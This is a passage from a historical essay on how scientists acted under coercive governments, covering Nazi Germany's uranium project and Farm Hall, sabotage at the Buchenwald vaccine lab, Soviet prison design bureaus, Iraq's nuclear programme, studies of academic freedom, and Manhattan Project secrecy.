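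Otmar von Verschuer, who became director in 1942, had supervised Josef Mengele's medical doctorate. Mengele became a camp doctor at Auschwitz in 1943 and sent blood samples to Berlin for Verschuer's research on proteins. He also sent the eyes of murdered Sinti prisoners to Karin Magnussen, a biologist at the institute who was studying eye colour. Verschuer later denied knowing what happened at Auschwitz, but in 1944 he had told his research funder that Mengele was working with him as a doctor in the camp.

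Money does not explain the institute's conduct very well. By Hachtmann's figures, the combined budgets of a group of the society's biological and medical institutes, including this one, were only 13 per cent higher in 1944 than in 1932/33. The budgets of the physical and technical institutes more than doubled over the same period. Verschuer and his predecessor, Eugen Fischer, had promoted eugenics long before Hitler took power, and the regime gave them the chance to put it into practice. In 1951 Verschuer became professor of human genetics at Münster.

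### Telling the motives apart

Scientists who complied might have done so because they wanted better posts, agreed with the government, feared it, knew only a small part of the project or were following colleagues. Most of them probably had several of these reasons, and after 1945 they had good cause to emphasise fear and ignorance.

The best way to test a claim of fear is to ask what someone did when there was no threat. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society's weapons research began under a democracy, which suggests conviction. It also helps to ask what happened to people who refused. The political scientist Jürgen Falter studied Nazi Party members and found no evidence that they had been forced to join, although many said after the war that they had been. According to The National Interest's *The Truth About Hitler's Army*, almost half a million people left the party while Hitler was in power. Falter's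 finding is compatible with the pressure on junior academics at Kiel, who risked their careers, but not their lives, by staying out of the party.

In wartime, it was harder to tell whether scientists acted out of fear or for advantage. In March 1942 Vögler, by then the society's president, got the army to exempt all the society's employees from military service. A young physicist who joined a weapons project might have done so mainly to avoid the eastern front.

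Ambition and belief are hard to tell apart among young scientists, who had more to gain from the purge but had also studied at universities where Nazi students were influential. Someone who joined the party in 1930, when membership could harm an academic career, probably believed in the cause, while someone who joined only once promotion required it probably did so out of ambition.

Ignorance is a better excuse for some people than for others. An engineer who calculated airflow in Göttingen may have known little about Mittelbau-Dora. Von Braun's letter rules out that excuse for him, and Verschuer's report badly weakens it for Verschuer. A narrow task could hide the purpose of the work from junior staff, but not from the people who divided up the tasks.

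The evidence on colleagues is suggestive. The economists Bosshart and Deter find that later party members tended to come from workplaces, communities and families where some people had already joined. Loyalty could explain this pattern, but so could employers who pressured all their staff, or friends who already agreed about politics.

### Russia in March 2022

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia's invasion of Ukraine began, the science newspaper *Troitsky Variant* published an open letter against the war from Russian scientists and science journalists. Several hundred people signed at first, and about 8,000 eventually did. Even if all of them had been researchers working in Russia, they would have made up only about 2 per cent of the country's researchers.

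On 4 March the Russian Union of Rectors published a statement supporting President Vladimir Putin's decision and calling on universities to stand by the army and the president. About 180 university heads, roughly a quarter of the country's total, had signed it when it appeared, and more signed later. The European University Association suspended twelve Russian members whose leaders had signed.

Opponents of the war faced harsher consequences. Ilya Matveev and Evgeny Roshchin, both now in exile, describe these consequences in *Insights from Russia on Academic Freedom During War*, published by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). The security service or other officials approached some signatories of antiwar letters and forced them to withdraw their names, resign or leave the country. By 2024 the human rights group OVD-Info had counted civil cases against 106 academics and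 criminal cases against 23. The justice ministry also declared some scholars "foreign agents", which bars them from teaching at state universities.

Matveev and Roshchin warn against treating the silence of most Russian academics as support. They believe there is at least as much hidden resistance as compromise, and they count honest research and teaching as resistance. This definition is generous, because a physicist can teach honestly for years without causing the government any trouble.

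The rectors' signatures are not much better evidence of belief, because the state could dismiss the rectors at will. Signing also did not protect Vladimir Mau, who headed the presidential academy where Roshchin had worked. He signed the statement in March, and in June the authorities detained him in a fraud case, which they dropped that autumn.

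## Quiet sabotage: what is documented and what was claimed later

After 1945, some German physicists implied that they had only pretended to obey. People often use "sabotage" to describe four kinds of conduct that need different proof.

| Conduct | What the scientist does | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiling | Deliberately makes something that does not work | A faulty product, and proof that its maker knew how to make a good one |
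| Slowing | Takes longer than the task needs | Instructions from the time, or a similar team that worked much faster |
| Withholding | Keeps back an idea or result that would help | A private calculation, or a remark to a friend, from before the outcome was known |
| Lacking zeal | Does the assigned work and proposes nothing more | Opportunities that the scientist understood and let pass |

Lack of zeal is the easiest to show, but it is hardly sabotage, since a bored or sceptical person behaves the same way. Withholding ideas is the hardest to show, because the record looks the same whether someone suppressed an idea or nobody thought of it.

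### The German uranium project

In September 1939 Army Ordnance, the German army's weapons office, called up leading nuclear physicists to find out whether fission could help in the war. Heisenberg became their chief theorist. That winter he reported that a reactor could produce energy. He added that almost pure uranium 235, a form that makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, would be far more powerful than any other explosive.

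In early 1942 the army needed weapons quickly and withdrew from the project, which the Reich Research Council took over. In June the physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources they had, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*. Speer gave up on a bomb, but research on reactors continued. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) cites an estimate of 10 million marks for the whole wartime project, whereas the V-2 missile cost 2 billion.

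The advice to Speer looks sincere. The Manhattan Project, which had far more money and was safe from bombing, also took about three years. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, points out that the two countries made opposite decisions at about the same time. The Germans thought a bomb would come too late for the war, and the Americans thought the war might last long enough for a bomb to decide it.

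### What the physicists said at Farm Hall

From July 1945 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and recorded them with hidden microphones. Heisenberg laughed at the idea that the house might be bugged. On 6 August the scientists heard about Hiroshima.

That evening Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's younger colleague, suggested that they had failed because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Otto Hahn, the co-discoverer of fission, replied that he did not believe this but was thankful they had not succeeded. Later Erich Bagge, who had worked on separating uranium, called Weizsäcker's claim absurd and said it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of all of them. Bagge also remembered a meeting in September 1939 at which two senior physicists had insisted the work must be done.

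Weizsäcker was not consistent either. The same evening he said that with an earlier start and some luck they might have had a bomb by the winter of 1944–45. That first night, the scientists also treated sabotage as grounds for blame as well as pride. Weizsäcker privately accused Walther Gerlach and Kurt Diebner, who had administered the project, of sabotage. Gerlach, who was heard sobbing in his room, feared that Germans at home would accuse them all of it.

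Heisenberg was more guarded. He said he had never thought the German physicists would make a bomb and was glad, at the bottom of his heart, to be working on a reactor. He also said they would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 men. This could equally mean that he had scruples about the weapon or that he was afraid to promise Hitler's government something that might fail. Bagge thought that if Germany had spent 10 billion marks for nothing, the physicists would have been beheaded.

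The scientists soon settled on a common story. Max von Laue, the only one of the ten who had not worked on uranium, wrote to his son on 7 August about the failure to build a bomb. He gave practical reasons and added that basically none of them had wanted to put such a weapon in Hitler's hands (quoted in the historian Mark Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, 2024). On 8 August the group said in a written statement that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the technical means available in Germany. Laue later called the agreed version the *Lesart*, or "reading".

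Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) warns against treating the transcripts as a full record. The British transcribed only what they thought important and reused the disks, and all but a few passages survive only in English translation. Even so, the first night's talk is better evidence than anything the physicists published later, because they had not yet agreed on what to say.

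### Heisenberg's arithmetic

Much of the argument is about how well Heisenberg understood critical mass, the smallest amount of uranium 235 in which a chain reaction will keep growing. On 6 August he told Hahn that a bomb would need tons of uranium 235. He reasoned that each fission releases about two neutrons, which split two more nuclei, so after 80 doublings the reaction has split 2^80 nuclei, or about 10^24, enough for a huge explosion. A neutron travels about 6 centimetres between one fission and the next, in a random direction each time. After N random steps it is typically √N step lengths from where it began, so 80 steps take it √80 × 6, or about 54, centimetres. A uranium sphere with that radius weighs more than 12 tonnes.

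The answer is much too large because Heisenberg was trying to keep the neutrons in for all 80 steps. A bomb can lose many neutrons through its surface as long as fission produces them faster than they escape. In a lecture to his colleagues on 14 August, he used a proper method and got a radius of 6.2 centimetres, which corresponds to about 19 kilograms.

The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who edited and annotated the transcripts, concluded that Heisenberg had not understood how a bomb works. In a comment quoted in *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, took the lecture as proof that Heisenberg had not worked on a bomb, because Heisenberg lacked information he could have derived if he had tried.

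Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, defend Heisenberg's competence. They argue that he could have worked out the critical mass from his own report of 1939–40, and that he used the crude method on 6 August only because Hahn was a chemist. Hahn immediately objected that Heisenberg had once told him a bomb needed very little uranium 235, which helps their case.

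Heisenberg's quick recovery suggests that he could have solved the problem during the war, but it does not tell us whether he chose not to or never bothered. Nobody has produced evidence that he found the answer and hid it. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Gottstein, 2016), which is sympathetic to him, says that he refrained from calculating a precise value. But it also says he was relieved that the cost of a bomb spared him from having to choose between obeying, refusing and sabotaging, which, if right, means that he never sabotaged anything.

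### Copenhagen, September 1941

Heisenberg's defenders also point to his visit to Niels Bohr, his former mentor, in occupied Denmark. According to The New York Review of Books, no one disputes that Heisenberg told Bohr that atomic bombs were possible and that Germany had a programme. After the war, Heisenberg said he had wanted Bohr to help arrange for physicists on both sides not to build them.

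Bohr's memory differed from Heisenberg's version. After reading that version in 1957 or soon after, he drafted a reply that he never sent. In the draft, reproduced in Rollins College's *Bohr to Heisenberg 1956*, Bohr wrote that Heisenberg had given him the firm impression that "everything was being done in Germany to develop atomic weapons". He also recalled that Heisenberg and Weizsäcker were sure Germany would win. In other drafts, according to Physics Today's *Bohr Letters Clarify Mystery* (2002), he found it understandable that Heisenberg might have forgotten his own views from early in the war.

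Bohr's drafts weaken Heisenberg's story but do not settle the matter. According to the Niels Bohr Archive's *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting*, Bohr wrote them at least sixteen years after the meeting, mostly in response to other people's accounts, and repeatedly got the date wrong. Whatever Heisenberg intended, the visit did nothing to slow the Allies. Reed adds that a message saying the Germans were not building a bomb would probably have looked like disinformation.

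### Deliberate restraint or lack of interest

The journalist Robert Jungk popularized the claim of restraint in *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956), which depicted the German physicists as conspiring to keep the bomb from Hitler. He relied on interviews with Heisenberg and Weizsäcker, and later admitted that they had deceived him. He called his book an example of wishful thinking in history.

Thomas Powers went further in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), writing that Heisenberg "killed" the project. Powers had one piece of wartime evidence. In the spring of 1941, a refugee physicist brought America a message from Fritz Houtermans, a colleague in Berlin, saying that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work as much as he could. This is the kind of evidence needed to support a claim that he slowed the work, though it is second-hand. The same message warned that many German physicists were working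 hard on a bomb and might soon succeed.

Other evidence from the time suggests that Weizsäcker did not oppose the bomb on principle. In July 1940 he told Army Ordnance that a reactor could produce a new element suitable for explosives, though he had no need to suggest this.

Walker finds no conspiracy. He argues that the German state never made the industrial effort a bomb required, but that the scientists did as much as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues sharply dispute his claim about the scientists. They note that two refugees in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out the basic physics of a bomb in a few days in early 1940, while the Germans never did so and nobody asked them to. In *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (2023), Popp and de Klerk add that the Germans did no work on plutonium and kept their reactor experiments too small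 to sustain a chain reaction.

Popp and colleagues make the stronger argument about zeal, but a lack of zeal probably made little difference to the war. They estimate that Germany lacked the means to build a uranium bomb, and that it would have had a small chance of building a few plutonium bombs only if a large programme had begun by about the middle of 1940.

### The Buchenwald vaccine

Prisoners at the Buchenwald concentration camp have a much stronger claim to sabotage. Typhus was a serious military problem. *Before thalidomide* reports that more than 15,000 German soldiers on the eastern front caught it in the winter of 1941–42, and that it killed 10 to 20 per cent of patients before antibiotics. In 1943 the SS set up a laboratory at Buchenwald where prisoners made a typhus vaccine for its troops.

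At first, the prisoners made useless vaccine by accident. Few of them knew much about typhus, and they mistook other things under the microscope for the germ. Ludwik Fleck, a Jewish bacteriologist, recognised the mistake when he arrived from Auschwitz. *The Fantastic Laboratory of Dr. Weigl* (Teo, 2015) recounts that Fleck was an expert whom the typhus researcher Rudolf Weigl had recruited as a student during the First World War. The prisoners did not tell the SS about the mistake. They kept making large amounts of useless vaccine for the troops, and made a small amount of effective vaccine for fellow prisoners.

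This was deliberate spoiling, because the same people made both a good product and a bad one. The evidence comes from the prisoners, who had every reason to be proud of what they did, but Fleck and Eugen Kogon, the prisoner who worked as the SS doctor's clerk, both wrote about it as early as 1946. Nobody knows how many soldiers fell ill as a result.

The SS would almost certainly have killed the prisoners if it had discovered the sabotage. A useless batch could also have killed other prisoners as well as soldiers, because SS doctors at Buchenwald tested typhus vaccines by infecting prisoners.

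*Resistance by applied immunology* describes how two Polish doctors, Eugeniusz Łazowski and Stanisław Matulewicz, gave patients harmless injections that made them test positive for typhus. The doctors did this to protect local people from deportation for forced labour. The details come mainly from Łazowski's own account.

### René Carmille's census

René Carmille, an army comptroller, ran the national statistics agency of Vichy France, the government that collaborated with Germany. In 1941 Vichy required Jews to register, and its office for Jewish affairs wanted Carmille's agency to process about 110,000 of the registration forms with its punched-card machines. La Jaune et la Rouge (2020), the alumni magazine of his engineering school, says he gave spoken instructions to delay the work. Three years later, when the Germans arrested him in February 1944, the agency had produced only an unfinished,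 anonymous count. He died in Dachau in January 1945.

The delay is well established, but the motive is harder to prove, because spoken instructions leave no written record and an agency in wartime France might have been slow anyway. Still, three years is a very long time for 110,000 forms. Carmille also belonged to the Resistance, which makes a deliberate delay more believable but also means he may have been arrested for something other than the delay.

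His record also has faults. The agency's own 1941 census of occupations asked people whether they were Jewish. La Jaune et la Rouge says the answers were used only to excuse some young Jewish men from compulsory youth camps, but collecting them was dangerous. The agency also helped the interior ministry reorganise its files on individuals. Delaying one set of cards could not stop the deportations, because the police had their own lists. The delay may have made some people harder to find, but nobody can say how many.

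### What officials say they would do

Surveys of civil servants give some idea of how common willingness to resist quietly is, at least in democracies. Schuster and colleagues invited 26,616 Brazilian federal officials to take a 2017 survey. About 15 per cent responded, and 1,695 answered all the questions on motivation and sabotage. The researchers asked officials to imagine that managers insisted on a policy the officials were convinced would seriously harm society.

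| Response | Would do it at least "often" |
|---|---|
| Try to persuade managers to stop the policy | 64.3% |
| Privately urge colleagues not to carry it out | 38.3% |
| Resign | 33.7% |
| Privately inform outside groups or the media | 30.4% |
| Privately disobey | 25.1% |
| Privately undermine the policy inside the agency | 24.4% |

Only 12.3 per cent said they would often do all four private acts. Officials who were closely supervised or thought they could easily be dismissed were less willing to do them. Managers were less willing than their subordinates to sabotage, but more willing to object or resign.

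People may also hide such intentions from a survey, so Lobo, Marinho and colleagues (2025) used list experiments with 557 Brazilian government attorneys. Some people see a list of harmless statements, and others see the same list with a sensitive one added. Everyone says only how many statements apply to them, so the difference between the two averages shows how common the sensitive answer is without exposing anyone. Many of the attorneys were willing to neglect undemocratic orders, but fewer were willing to sabotage them. In *Bureaucratic Resistance in Times of Democratic Backsliding*, Guedes-Neto and Peters (2025) also found considerable willingness to resist among 942 officials in Brazil, Britain and the United States, with the highest level in Brazil.

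All these people were describing what they would do in an imaginary case, and officials facing real governments seem to do less. *Career Civil Servants' Socially Embedded Responses to Democratic Backsliding* (2025) cites studies of officials under Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil and during Donald Trump's first term, which found that they mostly withdrew and few actively resisted. Its own survey of Israeli officials found that those who saw the government's 2023 plan to weaken the Supreme Court as a threat to democracy were more inclined to leave and less inclined to speak up or work hard.

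### Conditions and harms

The Buchenwald prisoners and Carmille both worked for people who could not easily check their work. The SS doctor in charge of the vaccine, Erwin Ding-Schuler, knew less about typhus than Fleck did. Few officials in Vichy knew how long it should take to process a census by machine. This fits Schuster and colleagues' finding about supervision.

Saboteurs also had to trust the people around them. One informer in the vaccine laboratory could have had everyone killed. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes an experiment with Brazilian officials in which disagreement among colleagues made people less willing to resist silently. Sabotage also depended on the authorities regarding delay or failure as normal, as they usually do in research. If every failure looks suspicious, saboteurs and everyone else are in more danger.

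In the Soviet Union, such suspicion led to the 1928 trial of 53 engineers and managers from the coal mines around Shakhty, who were accused of "wrecking" the mines for their former owners and foreign powers. Mines had flooded and machinery had broken down for ordinary reasons, such as poor maintenance and pressure to produce more. The prosecution treated these failures as evidence of a conspiracy and relied heavily on confessions. The court sentenced eleven men to death, and the government executed five.

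The police arrested thousands more engineers over the next three years. Those who remained had good reason to avoid risky decisions and to keep quiet about faults they might be blamed for, so managers knew less about what was wrong with their mines and factories. Real sabotage also damages honest reporting, because a saboteur has to lie about the work and unwitting colleagues may rely on the false results. In June 1931 Stalin called for better treatment of the old engineers, because industry could not do without them.

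## How well research worked under coercion

Stalin's milder policy towards engineers did not last. In 1937 and 1938 the police arrested many of the country's leading aircraft and rocket designers, then put some back to work in prison. Yet the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb by 1949. Saddam Hussein's Iraq also coerced its scientists and spent heavily on nuclear weapons, but never got one.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

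The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, four years after Stalin put Beria in charge of the project. War had ruined much of the country, but the project had first claim on money, materials and people. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence descriptions of the American plutonium bomb, and Kurchatov's team largely copied the design. The Soviets estimated that the uranium their search teams took from defeated Germany saved at least a year.

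Beria used both rewards and threats. The leading scientists lived far better than ordinary citizens. But Harrison, citing Holloway, notes in *The Market for Inventions* that the bomb's designers expected medals if it worked and prison or execution if it did not. Lateral's *Science in the Sharashki* repeats a story in which Stalin told Beria to leave the physicists in peace, adding, "We can always shoot them later."

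It is hard to say how much the fear contributed. The Americans had built a bomb in about three years without that fear, and after Hiroshima many Soviet physicists sincerely wanted their country to have one. Fear probably affected the choice of design. By 1949 Khariton's group had worked out a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own, but it tested the American design first because that design was known to work, and did not test its own until 1951.

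### Designers in prison

A *sharashka* was a prison laboratory where the secret police made arrested scientists and engineers work, usually on weapons. The best known held the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and many of his colleagues. According to HistoryNet, the state wanted new aircraft, so the guards did not starve or torture them.

The Soviet state got some good aircraft from imprisoned designers. One of them, Vladimir Petlyakov, designed a fast escort fighter. In 1940 Stalin ordered him to turn it into a dive-bomber within 45 days. The result, the Pe-2, entered service in March 1941 and became the most successful Soviet twin-engined aircraft of the war.

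The rocket engineer Sergei Korolev also worked under Tupolev as a prisoner. The police had arrested him on 27 June 1938, and he received a ten-year sentence. NASA (2013) reports that his colleague Valentin Glushko seems to have avoided the camps by denouncing Korolev, though the order of events is uncertain. The two later built rockets for the Soviet space programme, though they loathed each other.

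Even in prison, designers needed some reason to try hard, and a successful design could bring release. In 1947, to mark the tenth anniversary of one prison bureau, two ministers asked Stalin for permission to decorate former "enemies of the people" who had worked there.

The Pe-2 is evidence that prisoners could do excellent work, but Tupolev and Petlyakov had designed successful aircraft before their arrests. A fair test would compare prison bureaus with free ones with equally good staff, but this is difficult because the police arrested designers together with their teams.

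The police wrongly believed that forced labour cost nothing, according to the historian Asif Siddiqi, whose work David-Fox (2016) summarises in *From Bounded to Juxtapositional*. They even arrested geologists and other specialists because the camps' mines and factories could use them, but this took those specialists away from the employers who had needed them before.

The arrests also stopped work that the army wanted. Harrison finds a complete break in rocket research during the Great Terror of 1937–38. He cites Siddiqi's account of an army-founded rocket bureau that collapsed in 1939 as its staff denounced one another and the police took away the director.

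Officials could not tell good engineers from bad ones until a project ended, so untalented people could hide comfortably in military research. Harrison also suggests that terror might have helped by scaring some of them off, while people who cared passionately about aircraft stayed. The idea is ingenious but hard to test, and the arrests were a very poor way of separating good engineers from bad. The state arrested Tupolev and Korolev, and executed another chief designer, Konstantin Kalinin.

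### Why newer bomb projects did worse

Hymans argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that rulers who meddle in their scientists' work unintentionally sabotage their own weapons programmes. He starts from the fact that all seven states that seriously tried to build a bomb before 1970 succeeded, in seven years on average. Of the ten that had tried since, only three had succeeded, taking seventeen years on average, although the technology was older and better known.

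Hymans, a political scientist, thinks the main reason is management. Scientists work best when the state gives them ample resources, lets them control how they work and wins their commitment, usually through national pride. He expects such management more often in states whose rules and institutions restrain the leader. In what he calls neo-patrimonial states, where power is personal, a ruler can interfere on a whim.

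McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, debate the book with Hymans. One reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, points out that the Soviet Union was neo-patrimonial yet ran the second most efficient bomb programme in history, after the American one. Hymans attributes this to Soviet leaders' respect for the project's autonomy. That is a strange description of a project run by Beria, unless autonomy means only that the physicists made the technical decisions, and Kapitza complained that he lacked even that much autonomy.

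China is a similar exception, and Hymans studied it closely because it did not seem to fit his theory. He credits the program's success to General Nie Rongzhen, who shielded the nuclear scientists from political interference before China's first test in 1964. Hymans replies to his critics that institutions create tendencies that exceptional people can overcome. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because he can credit any success in a badly governed state to a capable manager.

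The slowdown has other possible causes. The early group included the world's leading industrial powers, and an international treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came into force in 1970. Fuhrmann complains that Hymans does not weigh such explanations carefully enough against his own. Hymans also tested his theory with a statistical index of how well governments function, but he calls the index very crude and puts little weight on it.

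Another reviewer, Gaurav Kampani, thinks the hardest problem for rulers is judging experts rather than motivating them. Secrecy makes this worse because it keeps out the colleagues who would normally check the work. In 1951 Argentina's president, Juan Perón, announced that the physicist Ronald Richter had achieved controlled nuclear fusion in a secret laboratory, but Richter had not.

### Iraq's scientists

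Hussain al-Shahristani, a nuclear chemist, was a senior adviser to Iraq's atomic energy commission when the police arrested and tortured him in December 1979. He has said that Saddam Hussein's half-brother then asked him to help build a bomb, and that he refused. He spent about eleven years in prison, much of it in solitary confinement, and escaped during the 1991 Gulf War.

Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist trained in Britain, appealed for the release of his colleague al-Shahristani. The authorities detained him too, for about twenty months. In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's main reactor, and Saddam wanted a secret programme to replace it. Jafar was released that autumn and agreed to lead the effort to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of uranium 235 until the uranium can be used in a bomb. Jafar cooperated after his detention, but al-Shahristani refused, so Saddam had to do without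 him.

The cooperation did not produce a bomb, and Kampani largely blames Jafar. Between 1981 and 1987 Saddam mostly left the scientists alone, but they made little progress. Jafar insisted on his own variant of electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to sort lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones, instead of the method the Americans had proved in the 1940s. He also kept his teams from talking to one another. In 1987 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took control, and Hymans describes the political pressure after that as suffocating.

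These accounts are compatible. A ruler who has jailed two leading scientists can discourage people from reporting bad news without visiting the laboratory. But nobody has shown that fear explains Jafar's technical choices, and Kampani adds that Iraq was short of skilled staff and had weak industry.

Historians and political scientists also disagree about how close Iraq came to a bomb. Hymans argues that it was never near one before 1991. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, concludes that it was dangerously close to a major breakthrough when the Gulf War ended the programme. She used documents and interviews to reconstruct the Iraqi and Libyan programmes for her book *Unclear Physics* (2016).

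Braut-Hegghammer's explanation differs from Hymans's. She argues that Saddam and Muammar Gaddafi had weakened their states to protect their own power. Saddam split Iraq's institutions into rival pieces, Gaddafi dismantled Libya's, and neither could then supervise his scientists properly. Libya did much worse than Iraq. The New York Review of Books notes that Libya started with almost nothing but oil money, while Iraq also had scientists.

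According to VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, Braut-Hegghammer found that neither Saddam nor Gaddafi made the bomb his first priority. This helps explain why Stalin succeeded where they failed. He was at least as brutal as Saddam, but he put the bomb first, and his state could build whole industries on his orders.

### Academic freedom and research output

In *Academic freedom and innovation*, Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how freedom affected research in 157 countries from 1900 to 2015. They used an index for which more than 2,000 experts rated scholars' freedom to research, teach, publish and speak, the independence of universities, and campuses' freedom from political surveillance.

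One study compared each country with itself over time and removed trends common to all countries. An increase of one standard deviation in academic freedom was associated with 41 per cent more patent applications two years later. Citations from later patents, a measure of patent quality, were also 29 per cent higher. These effects are large, but so is a change of one standard deviation, which is bigger than the typical variation within a single country over the period.

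Governments that free their universities often improve other things too, such as courts and trade, which makes the effect of academic freedom hard to isolate. When Audretsch and colleagues controlled for income, population and migration in a smaller sample, the effect on patents fell to about 32 per cent.

They also tried to isolate the effect of academic freedom with the two-step method that Becker and colleagues used for emigration, predicting academic freedom from how democratic a country had been in earlier years. This works only if democracy affects patents solely through academic freedom, and the economists acknowledge that some research finds a direct link. They made other estimates using past academic freedom, but lasting national conditions could affect both past freedom and present patents. Across these methods, the estimated effect on patents ranges from 37 to 61 per cent, and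 the effect on citations from 54 to 216 per cent. The range for citations is so wide that some of the estimates probably include the effects of things other than academic freedom.

China is an obvious exception. It scored below 0.25 on the index's 0-to-1 scale in 2021, yet it is one of the world's largest producers of patents. Patent counts are also a poor measure of secret weapons research, which coercive states have often wanted most.

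Chykina, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Less Academic Freedom Will Mean Fewer Collaborative Breakthroughs*, summarise their own studies of scientific papers. In 17 countries between 1981 and 2007, stronger academic freedom was associated with more and better research, as was universities' independence from the state. Both results held after they accounted for research spending, national wealth and student numbers. They think collaboration is part of the reason, since more than a quarter of papers in science, technology and medicine now have authors in several countries.

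Together, these studies make it likely that freedom helps research in general, but a government could not use them to estimate how much it would lose by coercing the staff of one well-funded laboratory.

### Copying and discovering

Soviet engineers did better when they had a working example to copy. Harrison counts about thirty major Soviet projects for new kinds of aircraft engine between 1932 and 1946: thirteen for jets, ten for steam turbines and seven for rockets. Officials had to choose among them while knowing less than the engineers they were funding. Britain, France, Germany and the United States also worked on steam-powered aircraft, but the Soviet Union probably spent more on them than the rest of the world combined before abandoning them in 1939.

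Harrison explains with an example why officials kept funding failing projects. Suppose a project will cost 100,000 roubles a year for two years and has a 25 per cent chance of a result worth 1 million. Its expected value is 250,000 roubles, so it is worth starting. After two years there is no result, the chance of success has fallen to 20 per cent, and the engineers want another 100,000. The expected value is now 200,000, twice the extra cost, so the official pays, though nobody would have approved the project at the start if it had been expected to cost 300,000. Funders anywhere can face this problem, but Soviet officials had no clear rules for ending a project, so they tended to pay until they lost patience, and some engineers were then imprisoned.

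By 1946 only two of the thirteen jet projects had led to workable engines. German and British engineers had meanwhile found designs that worked, and Stalin ordered his own engineers to copy them. They did so quickly and soon improved on them. Harrison thinks they could hardly have copied the jets so well without their own earlier research. Tupolev, by then free, also copied the American B-29 bomber.

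A working example helps a coercive state because officials can check progress against it. When nobody knows the answer, officials have to trust the scientists, and frightened scientists have good reason to hide bad results and propose projects that are unlikely to fail.

However, having an example to follow does not guarantee success. Iraq failed at electromagnetic separation even though the Americans had shown that it worked. Iraq did better with missiles, where its engineers could modify Soviet ones it had bought.

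Coercive states also produced new technology. Chertok's *Rockets and People* describes how Korolev's team quickly outgrew German missile technology and built the first intercontinental ballistic missile, which launched Sputnik in 1957. By then Korolev had been free for more than a decade and Stalin was dead.

Some Soviet physicists made important discoveries despite coercion. Kapitza discovered that liquid helium can flow without friction a few years after the state barred him from leaving the country. Landau published his theory of the effect in 1941, two years after leaving prison. The police controlled where both men could go, but officials did not tell them what to conclude about helium. Soviet geneticists did not have that freedom once Stalin had sided with Lysenko. Andrews notes that abstract mathematics also suffered less from political dogma.

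## Secrecy, clearances and loyalty tests in the United States

The United States built its atomic and hydrogen bombs without arresting the physicists who disagreed with it. Officials decided what each scientist could know and whom they could talk to. Officials also influenced who could go on working, through their control of clearances and research money. Scientists could resign, and those who dissented openly risked their careers more than their liberty.

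### How the controls worked

Scientists introduced the first of these controls themselves. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes how Leo Szilard and other physicists, afraid that Germany would build a bomb first, tried from February 1939 to keep findings about fission out of the journals. They had little success until 1940. One paper they then held back showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German physicists measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of, so this voluntary secrecy may have set Germany back considerably.

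Compartmentalization, the rule that nobody should learn more than their own task requires, also began with civilians. In 1940 the scientific administrators of the National Defense Research Committee adopted it because they wanted the armed forces to trust academics with secrets. The committee's secretary later said such rigid rules had been unnecessary. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the army from 1942, enforced compartmentalization even more strictly.

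Every Manhattan Project worker signed a pledge of silence and wore a badge showing their clearance level, and censors read the mail at Los Alamos, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy*. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes that nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. The army meant these rules to stop spies, but they also limited dissent, because most employees did not know they were making a bomb, so they could not object to its use.

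Officials could also stop people from finding other work. The chemist Martin Kamen, a co-discoverer of carbon-14, lost his job at Berkeley in 1944 because security officers suspected him of leaking secrets, though no court had convicted him of anything. James Franck, by then in Chicago, exchanged letters with Kamen about a post there. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Seven* quotes Franck's explanation that "the authorities" did not want Kamen in Chicago either.

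### Rotblat and the people who stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team because he feared a German bomb. He asked to leave late in 1944, when it became clear that Germany had given up on building one. Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account*, written some forty years later, that Groves had also unsettled him at a dinner in March 1944 by saying that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

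The head of security at Los Alamos then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the dated conversations in it were invented, and the officer admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, and his colleagues could hardly follow his example because they did not know why he had left.

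Holdren's *Retrospective* calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once Germany was out of the race for the bomb. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts peak employment at 125,310 and estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. Most of them built or ran factories without knowing their purpose, so it would be unfair to say they chose to stay. The much smaller group of scientists at Los Alamos did know, and even among them Rotblat was an exception.

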